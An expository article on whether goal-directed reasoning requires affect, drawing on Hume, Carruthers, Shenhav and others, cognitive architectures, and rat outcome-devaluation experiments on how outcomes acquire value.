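# Affect in Goal-Directed Reasoning and Cognitive Architectures

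## Affect, goals and cognitive architectures: the basic concepts

Affect is psychology's general term for states that are good or bad to some degree, such as pleasure, dread, irritation and calm. In goal-directed reasoning, an agent works out how to bring about a situation it prefers. Research on decisions long concentrated on reasoning and paid little attention to affect, but this has changed in recent decades. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2015) reviews 35 years of work and describes emotions as powerful and predictable drivers of choice, sometimes harmful and sometimes beneficial.

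Some philosophers, psychologists and builders of cognitive architectures (computer models of a whole mind) go further and hold that knowledge and logic alone cannot produce deliberate action. They think the agent must also represent an end state that it prefers, and that this preference must consist in affect. This can be a claim about how humans work, about what any possible agent must have, or about what is useful to build. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others. For example, an experiment on thirsty volunteers may show that human choice depends on affect without showing that every possible agent needs it.

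### Affect, felt and unfelt

Valence is the positive or negative side of an affective state, and arousal is its degree of activation, from calm to excited. The two vary separately. *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories* classifies elation as pleasant with high arousal, anger as unpleasant with high arousal, calm as pleasant with low arousal, and sadness as unpleasant with low arousal. *Conscious experience and emotion* notes that some psychologists doubt that arousal is a fundamental dimension. Valence matters more for reasoning about goals because it separates outcomes to seek from outcomes to avoid.

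Researchers disagree about whether affect has to be felt. According to Zhang and Winkielman (2026), in *How do Faces Influence Behavior?*, most neuroscientists and animal researchers use the word functionally, for whatever process sorts things into good and bad for the organism and readies it to approach or avoid them. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, by contrast, holds that conscious feeling is the essence of emotion, so an animal or infant that reacts to a threat without feeling anything has no emotion. The psychologist Kent Berridge (2018) replies in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that anyone may define emotion as a conscious feeling, but that a definition cannot settle whether the underlying process ever occurs without one.

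Part of Berridge's evidence comes from an experiment he ran with Winkielman and Wilbarger. Participants judged the gender of a neutral face, which appeared just after a happy or angry face had flashed up too briefly for them to notice. Later they got a pitcher of fruit drink. Thirsty participants poured, drank and were willing to pay more after happy faces and less after angry ones, but their ratings of their own mood did not change. Inferring unconscious affect from this is a strong claim, as *Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence* points out, and it relies heavily on the mood ratings. Zhang and Winkielman now allow another reading: the faces may have made the drink seem better or worse, in which case the valence was conscious but attached to the drink rather than to the participants' mood.

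Brain stimulation gives more direct evidence that bodily reactions and feelings can occur separately. Zhang and Winkielman describe eight people whose heart rate, breathing and skin conductance rose when researchers stimulated the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that responds to threats. Only one of them reported fear. Conversely, a patient known as S.M., who has no amygdala and behaves fearlessly in many situations, can still feel panic. LeDoux could still call a racing heart without fear a mere defence reaction, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about terminology.

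It is safest to use "affect" for any state with valence and some level of activation, and to reserve "feeling" for conscious experience. The distinction matters for claims about agents in general. The claim that every agent needs to feel something is much stronger than the fairly modest claim that every agent needs an internal state with positive or negative valence, which a program might well have.

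Affect also differs in its source. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone eating ice cream in a sunny park when a charity worker shows them a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old facing starvation, and asks for a donation. Distress at the photograph is integral affect, because it is caused by what the person is judging. The good mood from the sun and the ice cream is incidental affect. Its cause has nothing to do with Rokia, but it can still sway the decision because people may mistake it for a reaction to the request.

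Anticipatory affect is affect that someone has now, on imagining a future outcome, such as fear at the thought of losing a bet. It differs from what psychologists call anticipated emotion, which is a prediction about later feelings. Grimani, Yemiscigil and colleagues (2024), in *How do emotions respond to outcome values and influence choice?*, distinguish the two with survey questions. "How do you feel right now about choosing the gamble?" measures anticipatory affect, while asking people how they would feel if they had gambled and won nothing elicits a prediction. Both concern the decision at hand, so Grimani and colleagues count both as integral. But a prediction is a belief, and an agent with no affect of its own could hold it. In an earlier experiment by Schlösser and colleagues, students chose between 5 dollars and a coin flip for 10, and what they felt at that moment predicted their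 choices independently of what they expected to feel later.

### Goals, deliberation and intuition

A goal is a preferred end state, meaning a future situation that the agent represents and is disposed to bring about. A stone rolling downhill has no goal, because it does not represent the bottom where it will come to rest. A person can also imagine a flooded kitchen without having it as a goal, because they are not disposed to flood it.

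Experimenters use a stricter test for goal-directed action. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) requires that the action reflect knowledge of its outcome and that the agent want that outcome at the moment of choice. Neither criterion defines wanting. Reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory of how agents learn to choose actions that bring reward, represents it as a number, the utility of a situation. The utility of water, for example, rises with thirst. A large part of the dispute over whether goals require affect is whether such a number is already a form of affect or only serves a function that affect serves in animals.

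Deliberation is slow, stepwise reasoning that compares represented options and their consequences. An intuitive process produces a response or an evaluation quickly and automatically, without those steps. Dual-process theories assign intuition to "System 1" and deliberation to "System 2". *The Dual Process model* (Zucchelli, Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a traditional version of these theories with a newer one. In the traditional version, System 1 is intuitive and driven by affect, while System 2 is deliberate and logical. In the newer version, intuitions can also be logical. A problem can trigger a logical intuition and a rule of thumb together, and the closer they are in strength, the more likely the person is to deliberate and overturn the stronger one. If deliberation fails to overturn it, the person gives the rule-of-thumb answer and uses deliberation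 to justify it.

In *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior*, Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015) divide the control of action into three systems, one of them deliberate. They hold that all three rely on emotion, in the sense that they process the valence of events. This is a good reason not to start from the traditional division between intuition and deliberation, which assigns affect to intuition by definition and so makes any affect in deliberation look like an intrusion.

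### Planning, habit and Pavlovian reactions

In their scheme, goal-directed control plans from a model, which is stored knowledge of which actions lead to which situations. From the present situation, the agent builds a tree of possible actions and results, adds up the utilities along each branch, and takes the branch with the highest total. But with two options at every step, a tree ten steps deep already has 1,024 branches, so any real planner has to leave most of a large tree unexplored.

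Habitual control does without the tree. It keeps one stored value for each action, a running record of how well that action has paid, and corrects the value after every attempt:

new value = old value + α × (outcome received − old value)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If an action has a stored value of 10 and then yields a reward of 20, an α of 0.1 raises the value to 11. This update takes little computation, but the stored value reflects what the outcome used to be worth. To tell habits from plans, experimenters train rats to press a lever for sweetened water, then pair the water with a chemical that causes nausea. Rats with little training stop pressing, while rats with a lot of training keep pressing even though they no longer want the water.

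An experiment by Daw and colleagues, which Dolan and Dayan review, shows that people use both habit and planning. Participants made a first choice, which usually led to one situation and occasionally to another, and then a second choice, which might be rewarded. If a first choice leads to a reward by the rare route, a habit learner will repeat that choice because reward followed it. A planner will switch, because the other first choice usually leads to the situation where the reward was found. Participants did some of each, in proportions that varied widely, and relied on habit when they had to do a second demanding task at the same time.

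Pavlovian control, named after the physiologist Ivan Pavlov, consists of automatic approach and withdrawal. Things that mattered in evolution, such as food and pain, trigger these reactions, as do signals that have come to predict them, regardless of what the reactions achieve. In one procedure, an animal gets food only if it doesn't approach a signal for food, yet animals keep approaching for thousands of trials and get nothing. Gęsiarz and Crockett draw the contrasts roughly as follows.

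| | Planning from a model | Habit | Pavlovian reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the response | Inferred from knowledge | Learned from past rewards | Inborn |
| Needs working memory | Yes | No | No |
| Changes at once when the agent's needs change | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sensitive to the consequences of the action | Yes | No | No |

Pavlovian reactions change with current need, even though they don't depend on their consequences. Rats normally avoid a lever that signals very salty water, but after an injection that mimics salt deprivation they sniff, grasp and nibble it. These reactions can also alter how an agent carries out an action it chose for other reasons, rather than competing with that action. In one experiment, cues that had earlier accompanied money sped up people's movements towards a target and slowed their movements away from it.

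### Cognitive architectures

A cognitive architecture is a theory of the fixed structure of a mind, specified closely enough that someone can build it as a computer program. In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) estimate that there are around three hundred architectures and survey 84, including Soar, ACT-R, CLARION and LIDA. They warn against confusing an architecture with the agents that people build in it. For example, Rosie, an agent that runs on Soar, has a system for perceiving through physical sensors that Soar itself lacks. The same confusion can arise with affect. A program may avoid a loss because its architecture has a general mechanism for doing so, or because a programmer wrote a rule for that one task, and only the general mechanism amounts to a theory of how a mind works.

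The Common Model of Cognition describes what researchers agree a humanlike architecture must contain. It deliberately omits anything without a consensus, and it is not a program. Working memory, at its centre, holds what the agent is currently reasoning with. Two long-term memories and modules for perception and motor control surround it. Procedural memory holds skills as something like if-then rules, and can read and change everything in working memory. Declarative memory holds facts and can access only its own section of working memory, where it picks up a cue and returns what it has retrieved.

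Much of this runs in parallel, but behaviour comes one step at a time, from a cycle that takes about 50 milliseconds in humans, so ten seconds of thought would take about 200 cycles. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2025) explains that planning is a long run of ordinary cycles; the model has no separate module for it. Procedural memory also learns by reinforcement, so the model already has a place for records of what has led to reward. It has no agreed place for emotion, although *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2024) suggests one.

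### Two jobs

Suppose someone has to choose between two jobs. Job A brings a guaranteed gain of 20. Job B first costs 70, perhaps for training and tools, and then brings 140 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. The expected value of B is −70 + 0.8 × 140 = 42. An agent that chooses by expected value alone takes B.

Many people would choose A, but that alone would not show that affect was involved, because economists can model caution with a formula. In the one that Grimani and colleagues use, an amount *x* has utility *x* to the power γ, and a γ below 1 produces risk aversion. At γ = 0.5, an 80 per cent chance of 100 is worth only as much as a certain 64. A program could store γ as a fixed setting, with no affective state behind it. To show that affect matters, one has to find where it makes a difference in the reasoning, and a mind along the lines of the Common Model has at least four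 candidate points.

Affect may influence the choice of goal before any calculation begins. Someone frightened of debt may aim to avoid losing money rather than to earn the most, and so choose A without calculating anything. Affect may also influence what people remember. Västfjäll and colleagues compare it to a spotlight that directs people to some information over the rest. An anxious person may recall failed ventures more readily than successful ones and so underestimate B's chances. If the estimated probability drops below about 0.64, B is worth less than A.

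Affect can also enter during planning. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) found that people mentally working through sequences of choices stopped evaluating a sequence as soon as they came to a large loss. Anyone who does that with job B stops at the 70 and never reaches the 140. Finally, affect may enter when the agent judges the options, even after working both out in full. If the unease that B arouses counts against it, any penalty above 22 is enough to tip the choice to A.

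## The argument that a goal must carry affect

Anyone who compares the two jobs by expected value has already settled that more money is better than less. The calculation could not have settled it. Someone who cared nothing for money could accept that job B has the higher expected value and still stay in bed. The argument that goals need affect starts from this gap:

1. Reasoning finds means to ends, but it cannot set the ends.
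2. For an agent to pursue one end state deliberately rather than another, something must make that end state better for the agent.
3. Only affect can do this.
4. So an agent can deliberately pursue an end state only if its representation of that state carries affect.

David Hume supplied the first premise and a quick way to reach the third. The third premise is the weakest part of the argument, and later writers have defended it in ways that do not fit together well.

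### Reason and the passions

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume divides reasoning into two kinds and argues that neither produces a motive by itself. One kind works out relations between ideas, as arithmetic does. A merchant adds up an account to learn what sum will clear a debt, and he cares about the total only because he cares about the debt. The other kind traces causes and effects. When we expect pleasure or pain from something, we feel drawn to it or repelled by it, and the feeling spreads to whatever we think will cause or prevent that thing. Reasoning directs the impulse by finding these connections but does not create it, because someone indifferent to both the cause and the effect would not care how they were connected.

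Hume also argues that reason cannot restrain a passion, because only an impulse can oppose an impulse. If reason had an impulse of its own, it could also start an action by itself, which he has just denied. He therefore calls reason the "slave of the passions". When people seem to hold back a passion by reason, he thinks the restraint often comes from a "calm" passion, such as kindness to children, which disturbs them so little that they know it more by its effects than by any feeling.

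This is a good argument that a chain of reasons has to end in something the agent simply cares about, but a weaker one that this something is affect. Hume argues by elimination that since reason doesn't move us, passion must. That works only if there is no third possibility, and the calm passions make the category of passion so broad that a third would be hard to recognise.

In *For Love or Money*, Clore (2005) argues for affect more directly. He claims that people need a criterion for good outcomes to choose rationally, and that emotion provides one because joy or disappointment makes them experience an outcome as good or bad, rather than merely believe that it is. As evidence, he mentions the poor decisions of patients whose brain damage has dulled their access to their own affective reactions. However, on the theory of emotion that Clore helped develop, an outcome pleases people because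 it furthers a goal they already have, so it is hard to see how the pleasure could be the source of that goal.

### Emotion as a filter on reasoning

People know far more than any one decision requires, yet it seems that they would have to retrieve each fact to find out that it is irrelevant. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa calls this the philosophers' frame problem. He proposes that emotions solve it by controlling what stands out, so that people reason about only a few facts and options. In his view, emotions do this by briefly imitating the "encapsulation" of perception, which is its insensitivity to what the perceiver knows. In one well-known illusion, for example, two lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal. Similarly, a frightened person's knowledge may briefly have little effect on what stands out to them.

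Majeed, in *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?*, finds three reasons why reason could not filter for relevant information unaided. Checking every known fact would take too much effort. It would also take too long, as it does for a robot in a story by Daniel Dennett that goes through everything it knows while a bomb ticks. And if the agent has to check possible inferences as well as facts, there may be infinitely many of them. Majeed accepts that emotions do the filtering but denies that they must work like perception. Emotions pick things out by presenting them as good or bad, and they can draw on what the person knows when they do so. Dennett's robot, for example, would probably need to use what it knows about the exits. Encapsulation, which would cut emotions off from such knowledge, mainly saves effort and time, and the speed helps when there is a snake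 on the path.

De Sousa's problem arises even for an agent whose goal is settled, so solving it cannot show that goals need affect. The problem does show that reasoning needs a filter. De Sousa proposes, as a "very general biological hypothesis", that emotion is this filter. But none of Majeed's three reasons rules out a filter without valence, such as one that ranks facts by how often they have proved useful.

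### Pleasure as part of the imagined option

In *On Valence* (2023), the philosopher Peter Carruthers gives a detailed account of how affect could make one end state better than another. According to him, most affective states begin with an appraisal, a quick and often unconscious assessment of what something means for the agent. The appraisal has several separate effects. When a hiker meets a grizzly bear, their heart races, they have an urge to run, and the bear's approach seems bad. Only the last of these is valence, which he thinks matters most for decisions.

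To choose between options, a person imagines each one. The brain networks that would respond to the real event also respond to the imagined one, with some degree of pleasure or displeasure. This reaction becomes part of the representation, so the person pictures the option as good or bad rather than having a neutral picture and a separate feeling. They combine this with how likely the outcome is and how much effort it would take, and generally pick the option with the best overall valence, unless it conflicts with goals they already have. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers identifies desire with this kind of representation, so on his account, to want a job is to represent having it, with pleasure as part of that representation.

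Every option gets the same kind of reaction, so an agent can compare very different things, such as the taste of honey and the stings endured to get it. Cognitive scientists therefore often call valence a "common currency", though Carruthers prefers "common scale". He doubts that positive and negative valence lie on one line with a midpoint, because largely separate brain networks process them, but an agent can still compare their sizes and trade one off against the other. He likens valence to our sense of approximate number, which lets us see that one crowd is larger than another without counting or using any concept of number.

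Carruthers argues that pleasure also has content, because it represents its object as good. This goodness is adaptive value, roughly what helped the agent's ancestors and their relatives to survive and reproduce. Evolution fixed the value of some things, such as food when the agent is hungry and being liked by other people, and learning extends value to whatever predicts them. A strawberry can seem good to an agent that has no concept of fitness or even of goodness. Here Carruthers departs sharply from Hume, who held that a passion represents nothing and can be unreasonable only through a false belief that comes with it. Carruthers thinks a desire can itself be mistaken, because it can represent something as valuable when it isn't.

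### Altruism and duty

In an account of the book *Human Motives* (Carruthers, 2023), Carruthers (2024) argues that altruism is possible even if every choice is settled on a common scale of pleasure and displeasure. The objection is that someone who saves a life would really be acting to feel good afterwards or to escape the guilt of having stood by. Carruthers replies that the pleasure a rescuer feels on imagining the rescue represents saving the life as good, rather than forecasting a reward, so the rescuer acts for the sake of the other person's life. *Human Motives* also makes room for duty as a motive in its own right. By the same reasoning, keeping a promise could strike someone as good in itself, whatever they expect to feel afterwards.

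This defence depends on his theory of pleasure, which has a serious rival. *Beyond good and bad* (Barlassina, 2020) defends a view Barlassina developed with Max Khan Hayward, that a pleasant experience contains a command to get more of that experience and an unpleasant one a command to get less. On this view, someone choosing between pizza and pasta imagines tasting each and compares the experiences, whereas for Carruthers they imagine the food. Carruthers points out that if valence underlies all decisions and the command theory is right, every decision aims at some experience for the person who makes it.

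Both sides have awkward cases, and Barlassina describes one for the view that a desire is a representation with pleasure built in. Olivia is hungry and admires a cake in a shop window, then realises that she has left her wallet at home. The cake looks good to her, but her desire for it feels unpleasant. The best reply is probably that she has two reactions, pleasure in the cake she imagines and displeasure at not having it. Smithies describes unrequited love in this way in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*. Barlassina objects that every unfulfilled desire would then feel unpleasant, whereas a guitarist on her way to a concert enjoys looking forward to playing. But the guitarist expects to get what she wants and Olivia doesn't, so the balance of the two reactions could well differ.

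Carruthers objects that if horror at a gruesome road accident were a command to have less of the experience, people should look away, but many stare. He also points to people who give their lives for a revolution they will not see. Barlassina answers with studies in which extreme self-sacrifice followed intense collective experiences that left people feeling at one with their group. Such people can imagine the group's future pleasure as their own. This explanation may be right for armed insurgents, but it is less convincing for someone who dies saving a stranger. The case for placing altruism on a common scale of pleasure is therefore reasonable, but it depends on an unresolved dispute about valence.

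### What ranks one goal against another

Shenhav's argument for affect in *The affective gradient hypothesis* starts from a gap in psychological models of mental control. These models explain fairly well how people stick to a goal once they have one, for example by noticing errors or conflict and concentrating harder, but they don't explain why someone is writing a grant application at this moment rather than eating, answering the phone or going to the gym. Shenhav calls this the "homungoalus" problem, after the homunculus, the little person inside the head who makes the decisions in bad theories of mind. Adding up the expected rewards of every goal doesn't easily solve the problem, because what counts as a reward depends on one's goals. A fixed ranking of needs doesn't easily solve it either, because people put up with hunger and pain for social ends.

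He thinks that existing models get stuck because they all keep a kind of value that is separate from feelings. They differ in what they leave for feelings to do:

| Role of feelings | Example |
|---|---|
| By-product of a value computed without them | Happiness reflects how far recent results have beaten expectations |
| Source from which people learn values | Enjoying a meal raises the stored value of the restaurant |
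| Input at the moment of decision | Dread of a risk, or an unrelated bad mood, shifts the estimate |
| Driver of a separate impulsive system | A craving overrides a plan to eat healthily |

Each of these models owes an account of what the other kind of value is, how it relates to feelings and, where the two conflict, how the agent weighs them. Shenhav's solution is to drop it and let affect do all the work. His claim covers both planning and Pavlovian reactions, but not habits, which he sets aside as "value-free". It rests on five principles about the situations, or "states", that a person can represent:

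1. Every state has affective features. Eating a meal and paying a bill each have some valence and arousal, along with a particular quality such as the taste of the food.
2. These features appear when the person is in the state, remembers it or imagines it.
3. A state can come to mind unbidden, as when a poster recalls a restaurant, or through a deliberate search, as when someone considers where to have dinner. Both routes evoke the same affect.
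4. Several states can evoke affect at once, so the grant writer may feel hungry, dread the deadline and wonder about a new email.
5. The more accessible a state is, the more its affect stands out. Missing tomorrow's deadline may weigh more than winning the grant next year, because it seems closer and more likely.

Every available action makes some of these states more likely and others less. Working on the application brings submission closer, and opening the email ends a nagging uncertainty. Together the states form a gradient of attraction and repulsion, and the person moves towards better expected affect. The writer keeps writing while the thought of stopping feels worse, then turns to the email when its pull grows stronger. *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis* (Sensorimotor AI, 2026), a report of a talk by Shenhav, describes goals as "emergent properties of affect optimization". On this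 view, which reverses the four-step argument, a goal needs affect because it is only a pattern in how affect guides behaviour.

Shenhav also denies that any evaluation is "cold". Suppose an experimenter asks someone which of two shapes is larger. The correct answer depends on the shapes, but the person could press buttons at random or walk out. Shenhav thinks they make an effort because of how it would feel to do the task badly, or for others to see them do it badly. In his view, hot and cold decisions both involve affect and differ in how intense it is. For this to answer Hume's question, imagining failure has to evoke some affect now. If the person only predicted feeling bad, that prediction would be another belief, and we would still need to explain why it motivated them.

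The hypothesis does not require Carruthers's common scale. Shenhav allows that the brain might convert affective features into one measure, but he thinks each feature could instead directly influence the actions it bears on. He notes that it is hard to produce a feeling for the difference between having sushi and having tacos. The lack of a common scale fits Clore's view that goals, moral standards and tastes are distinct sources of value that cannot be converted into one another, so nobody can calculate the cost of disloyalty in dollars.

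But a person often cannot do two things at once, so something must settle which feelings they act on. Shenhav proposes that the stronger and more salient feelings win, but he leaves open how the competition works, including whether the aim is to feel as good as possible or to stay near some set level. This comes close to a common scale after all, applied to actions rather than outcomes. Replacing the ranking of goals with a competition between feelings may be progress, but the competition needs an explanation too. His version also makes altruism harder to defend. He describes giving money away as a conflict between the bad feeling of losing it and the good feeling of thinking about those it helps, which sounds like the hedonism that Carruthers set out to avoid.

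### Whether only affect can make an end better

Philosophers have proposed several alternatives to the third premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Someone who wants tea will usually enjoy the thought of it, but this theory doesn't require the enjoyment. Other philosophers identify desire with believing that something is good, or with having one's attention repeatedly drawn to reasons in its favour. On yet another theory, a desire is a representation that drives learning from reward, and a creature unable to feel anything could have one.

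Smithies argues against the first of these theories with a case from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man is disposed to turn on every radio he finds switched off, though he doesn't want music or news, or even to hear anything. He seems to have no reason for what he does. Smithies thinks the man lacks a desire because he takes no pleasure in the thought of the radios being on. On this view, to desire a thing is to be disposed to feel pleasure in it when one imagines it.

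The radio man case exposes an ambiguity in the second premise. If the question is what causes an agent to pursue an end, he is a counterexample to the third premise, since he goes out of his way to switch on radios but takes no pleasure in it. If the question is what makes the pursuit sensible from the agent's own point of view, pleasure is a plausible answer, but so is Quinn's answer, the thought that the end is good. Smithies objects that children and animals act on good reasons without any such thought. This shows that the thought isn't necessary, but it leaves open whether something other than pleasure could make the pursuit sensible.

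Smithies also considers someone who does their duty because it is right, with no pleasure in the thought of doing it and no displeasure at the thought of failing. Because he holds that affect is essential to desire, he is willing to say that this person does their duty without desiring to. He must therefore give up the principle, which many philosophers take from Hume, that every action needs a desire. The four-step argument needs both that principle and the claim that desire involves affect. The action-based theory can easily keep the principle, but it makes affect optional.

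Even Carruthers does not fully endorse the third premise as stated. Carruthers (2018) writes in *Valence and Value* that valence "seemingly" plays a fundamental role in motivating all intentional action, and his later work describes its role in decisions as "near-ubiquitous". He also distinguishes desires from goals. *Liking versus Wanting*, which he left unpublished because it overlapped with earlier work by others, goes further and argues that goals are more like intentions than feelings. People can acquire them by imagining the options and reacting with pleasure or displeasure, or directly and unconsciously, without valence. The paper's everyday example is a writer who takes a break to play a few games of solitaire, decides to stop, and then starts another that he doesn't expect to enjoy. A more serious example, consistent with experiments that separate wanting from liking, is addicts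 who plan carefully to get a drug they no longer expect to like.

If this is right, the argument's conclusion is too strong even for humans. Affect usually helps a person select a goal, but the goal need not carry affect once the person has adopted it, and some goals may form without affect.

### How far the word "affect" stretches

A defender of the argument could say that the dutiful person has a calm passion for duty and that the solitaire player feels some faint pull. This reply risks broadening "affect" to mean whatever makes an agent prefer one thing to another, which would make the third premise true by definition and therefore uninformative.

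Shenhav openly takes this risk by defining affect to include states that people would call neutral, and small variations around them. He does so because strong feelings are too rare to explain most ordinary choices. Under this definition, a participant's report of feeling nothing in particular doesn't count against the hypothesis.

The hypothesis still makes predictions if researchers measure affect separately from choice. Ratings of feelings should predict decisions better than objective amounts of reward do, and Shenhav cites studies in which they did. The brain may also represent an outcome in overlapping ways whether the person thinks of it automatically or deliberately. And people's regret should depend on the value of each option they considered, not just on the gap between their choice and the best alternative. The first test is less demanding than it looks, because the economists'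 formula for caution, which needs no affect, also departs from the objective amounts. Comparing the ratings with that formula would be more informative, as would removing affect to see whether planning stops. The claim is not established, and Shenhav does not treat it as true by definition, since he lists as an open question how far motivated behaviour can persist without affective input.

Allowing unfelt affect also broadens the term. Carruthers argues that valence can be unconscious because it helps determine what becomes conscious. Suppose a bored proofreader reads the word "island" and suddenly starts thinking about a Caribbean holiday. On his account, the word first activated memories unconsciously, and their positive valence then drew attention to them, so the valence must have preceded the daydream. He also counts the reward signals that sugar and fat send from the gut to the brain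 as unconscious pleasure. Others include consciousness in the definition. Smithies treats pleasure as a feeling, and *Affect is the Evaluative Context for the Brain's Shifting Goals* (2025) defines affect as a valenced "experience in consciousness". Shenhav takes affect to be part of conscious experience throughout waking life.

Carruthers's evidence and the experiment in which unseen faces changed how much thirsty people drank both give good reason to believe in evaluative signals that nobody feels. But if those signals count as affect, the argument can show at most that goals need valence, not that they need feeling. If affect has to be conscious, a defender must show that some feeling accompanies every deliberate goal, including the dull ones, and there is little evidence for that.

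### Which agents the argument covers

The first two premises apply to any agent that reasons about what to do, but the support for the third comes almost entirely from humans and other animals. De Sousa offered a biological hypothesis, Shenhav draws on research into human and animal motivation, and Carruthers explicitly writes about humans and nonhuman animals. Carruthers also ties the content of pleasure to evolutionary fitness. A computer program has no ancestors whose survival could give its signals that content, so his account would apply to it only if something else, such as the reward used in its training, could do so.

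To make the claim hold for every possible agent, a defender could count any internal ranking of outcomes as affect. A program that stores utilities would then have affect, and people who build such programs could accept the claim. The claim is more interesting if affect requires feeling, but then the argument gives no reason to think that other agents couldn't rank outcomes without feeling. Smithies discusses "Vulcans", imaginary conscious beings who never feel anything good or bad and so, on his theory, have no desires. But he allows that people can act on a belief about what is right without any desire to do so, and a Vulcan could presumably do the same.

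## How outcomes acquire value: experiments on hunger, aversion and choice

If goals depend on affect, changing an animal's reaction to a food should change how hard it works to get that food. Experiments on rats broadly confirm this, but until a rat has tasted the food again, it will often keep working for it even though the food would now disgust it. Researchers disagree about what this delay means for the connection between affect and goals.

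### The outcome devaluation test

The test used to distinguish habits from plans has three stages. First, a rat learns to press a lever for an unfamiliar food, such as sugar water. Next, the experimenter makes the food unattractive while the rat has no access to the lever. Finally, the experimenter returns the lever, which no longer produces anything, and counts how often the rat presses it.

The two common ways to make a food unattractive are to pair it with illness and to let the animal eat its fill. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats had 15 minutes with either food pellets or vanilla-flavoured sugar water, followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which causes illness. On alternate days they had the other food and a harmless injection. The experimenters repeated this two-day cycle five times. In *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the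 Expression of Incentive Motivation*, rats ate as much as they liked of one kind of pellet for an hour, which made that pellet less appealing for a while.

Experimenters withhold the food in the last stage because otherwise the rat could taste the bad food after each press and gradually learn to press less, without knowing what the lever was for. When the lever delivers nothing, the rat can rely only on what it learned earlier. A rat pressing out of habit would press as much as before, because pressing has never led to the bad food. The rat will press less from the start only if it combines two things it learned separately, that the lever brings sugar water and that sugar water is now unpleasant. An immediate drop in pressing is therefore evidence that the action is goal-directed. A second lever that delivers a different food helps rule out illness as the cause, because a rat that merely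 felt unwell would press both levers less.

### Rats that had to taste the food again

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that an aversion to the food is not enough to produce this drop. The lecture notes *Two Kinds of Motivational State* describe their 1991 experiment. Rats learned to press a lever for sugar water. The experimenters then made some rats ill immediately after they drank it, which created an aversion, and others ill after a delay, which did not. Before the final test, some rats in each group tasted the sugar water again, while the rest got plain water.

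| Illness | Tasted again before the test | Worked less for sugar water |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Sugar water | Yes |
| Immediate | Plain water | No |
| Delayed | Sugar water | No |
| Delayed | Plain water | No |

Rats in the second row had the aversion but had not yet experienced it by tasting the food again, and they kept pressing. This effect does not show up in the five-cycle procedure, because from the second cycle on the rats taste the food again before each new injection.

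Dickinson and Balleine use the term "incentive learning" for what happens at the second tasting. It also occurs with hunger and thirst. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain. One action earned dry pellets and the other sugar water. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. Sugar water was now the better choice, but the rats worked harder for it only if they had already drunk it while thirsty.

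Rats that learned to press for food while hungry didn't slow down when full until they had eaten that food while full. Likewise, rats that learned while full didn't speed up when hungry until they had eaten the food while hungry. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues replicated the first finding in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*. Burton and Balleine list further cases involving warmth, sex and drugs.

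Even the link between hunger and food seems to depend on some experience. According to Burton and Balleine, rat pups that had never eaten while short of food did not look for food when they were first deprived of it. The same was true of water and thirst.

### From bodily need to the value of a goal

In *Motivational control of goal-directed action* (1994), Dickinson and Balleine conclude that an animal has to learn what a food is worth in a given state by consuming it in that state. Hunger does not directly set the value the animal uses in planning. Burton and Balleine describe how this learning happens. Hunger changes how strongly the brain's motivational systems respond to the food. When a rat eats the food, that response produces an emotional reaction, which the rat associates with the food's taste and smell. Later, when the rat considers pressing a lever for the food, it uses the value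 it learned from that experience.

On this account, the felt reaction carries information from the system that tracks bodily need to the system that represents what levers do. Neither system has direct access to the other's information, but both are involved when the rat eats. The lecture notes *An Interface Problem* quote Dickinson and Balleine's summary, that goal-directed actions are thereby "liberated from the tyranny of primary motivation". This freedom also means that a goal can be out of date.

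Two further findings fit the account. *Conditioned taste aversion versus avoidance* reports that pairing food with illness reduced rats' lever pressing less if they had received an anti-nausea drug during the pairing, so the nausea itself seems to matter. *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) examined rats with damage to a region that processes taste. The rats learned to work for food normally, but in unrewarded tests, eating one food until they were full affected their choices less than usual. They adjusted their choices when they could taste the food during the test. Damage to this region therefore seems to impair the memory of a food's value more than the reaction to the food.

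However, none of these experiments measures whether the rat consciously feels anything, so they support a role for affective reactions only in the broad sense that includes unfelt ones. While the rat presses, it may be using a stored value with no affect attached, in which case affect is the source of the goal's value but isn't needed each time the rat pursues it. Or the thought of the food may still evoke the old pleasure, as Carruthers's account of imagined options would allow. The experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because the rat would press the same number of times in either case.

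### Results without a second taste

Some animals do adjust immediately. The rats described earlier approached a salt signal as soon as they needed salt, although they had never tasted salt in that state. Dayan's *Motivated Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar study by Berridge and Schulkin. They gave rats salty water with one added flavour and sugar water with another, then induced a need for salt for the first time in the animals' lives. When offered both flavours in plain water, the rats immediately preferred the one that had accompanied salt, and their facial reactions to it became positive.

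Dickinson and Balleine attribute such results to Pavlovian control, which responds directly to current need. Dayan reviews an experiment that supports the division. Hungry rats learned to perform two actions in sequence to get a pellet. When tested full, the rats performed the first action as often as hungry rats did, but performed the second, which was nearer the food, much less often. After eating some pellets while full, they also performed the first action less often. Dickinson and Balleine's interpretation is that Pavlovian control governs the second action, while the first depends on the learned value of the goal.

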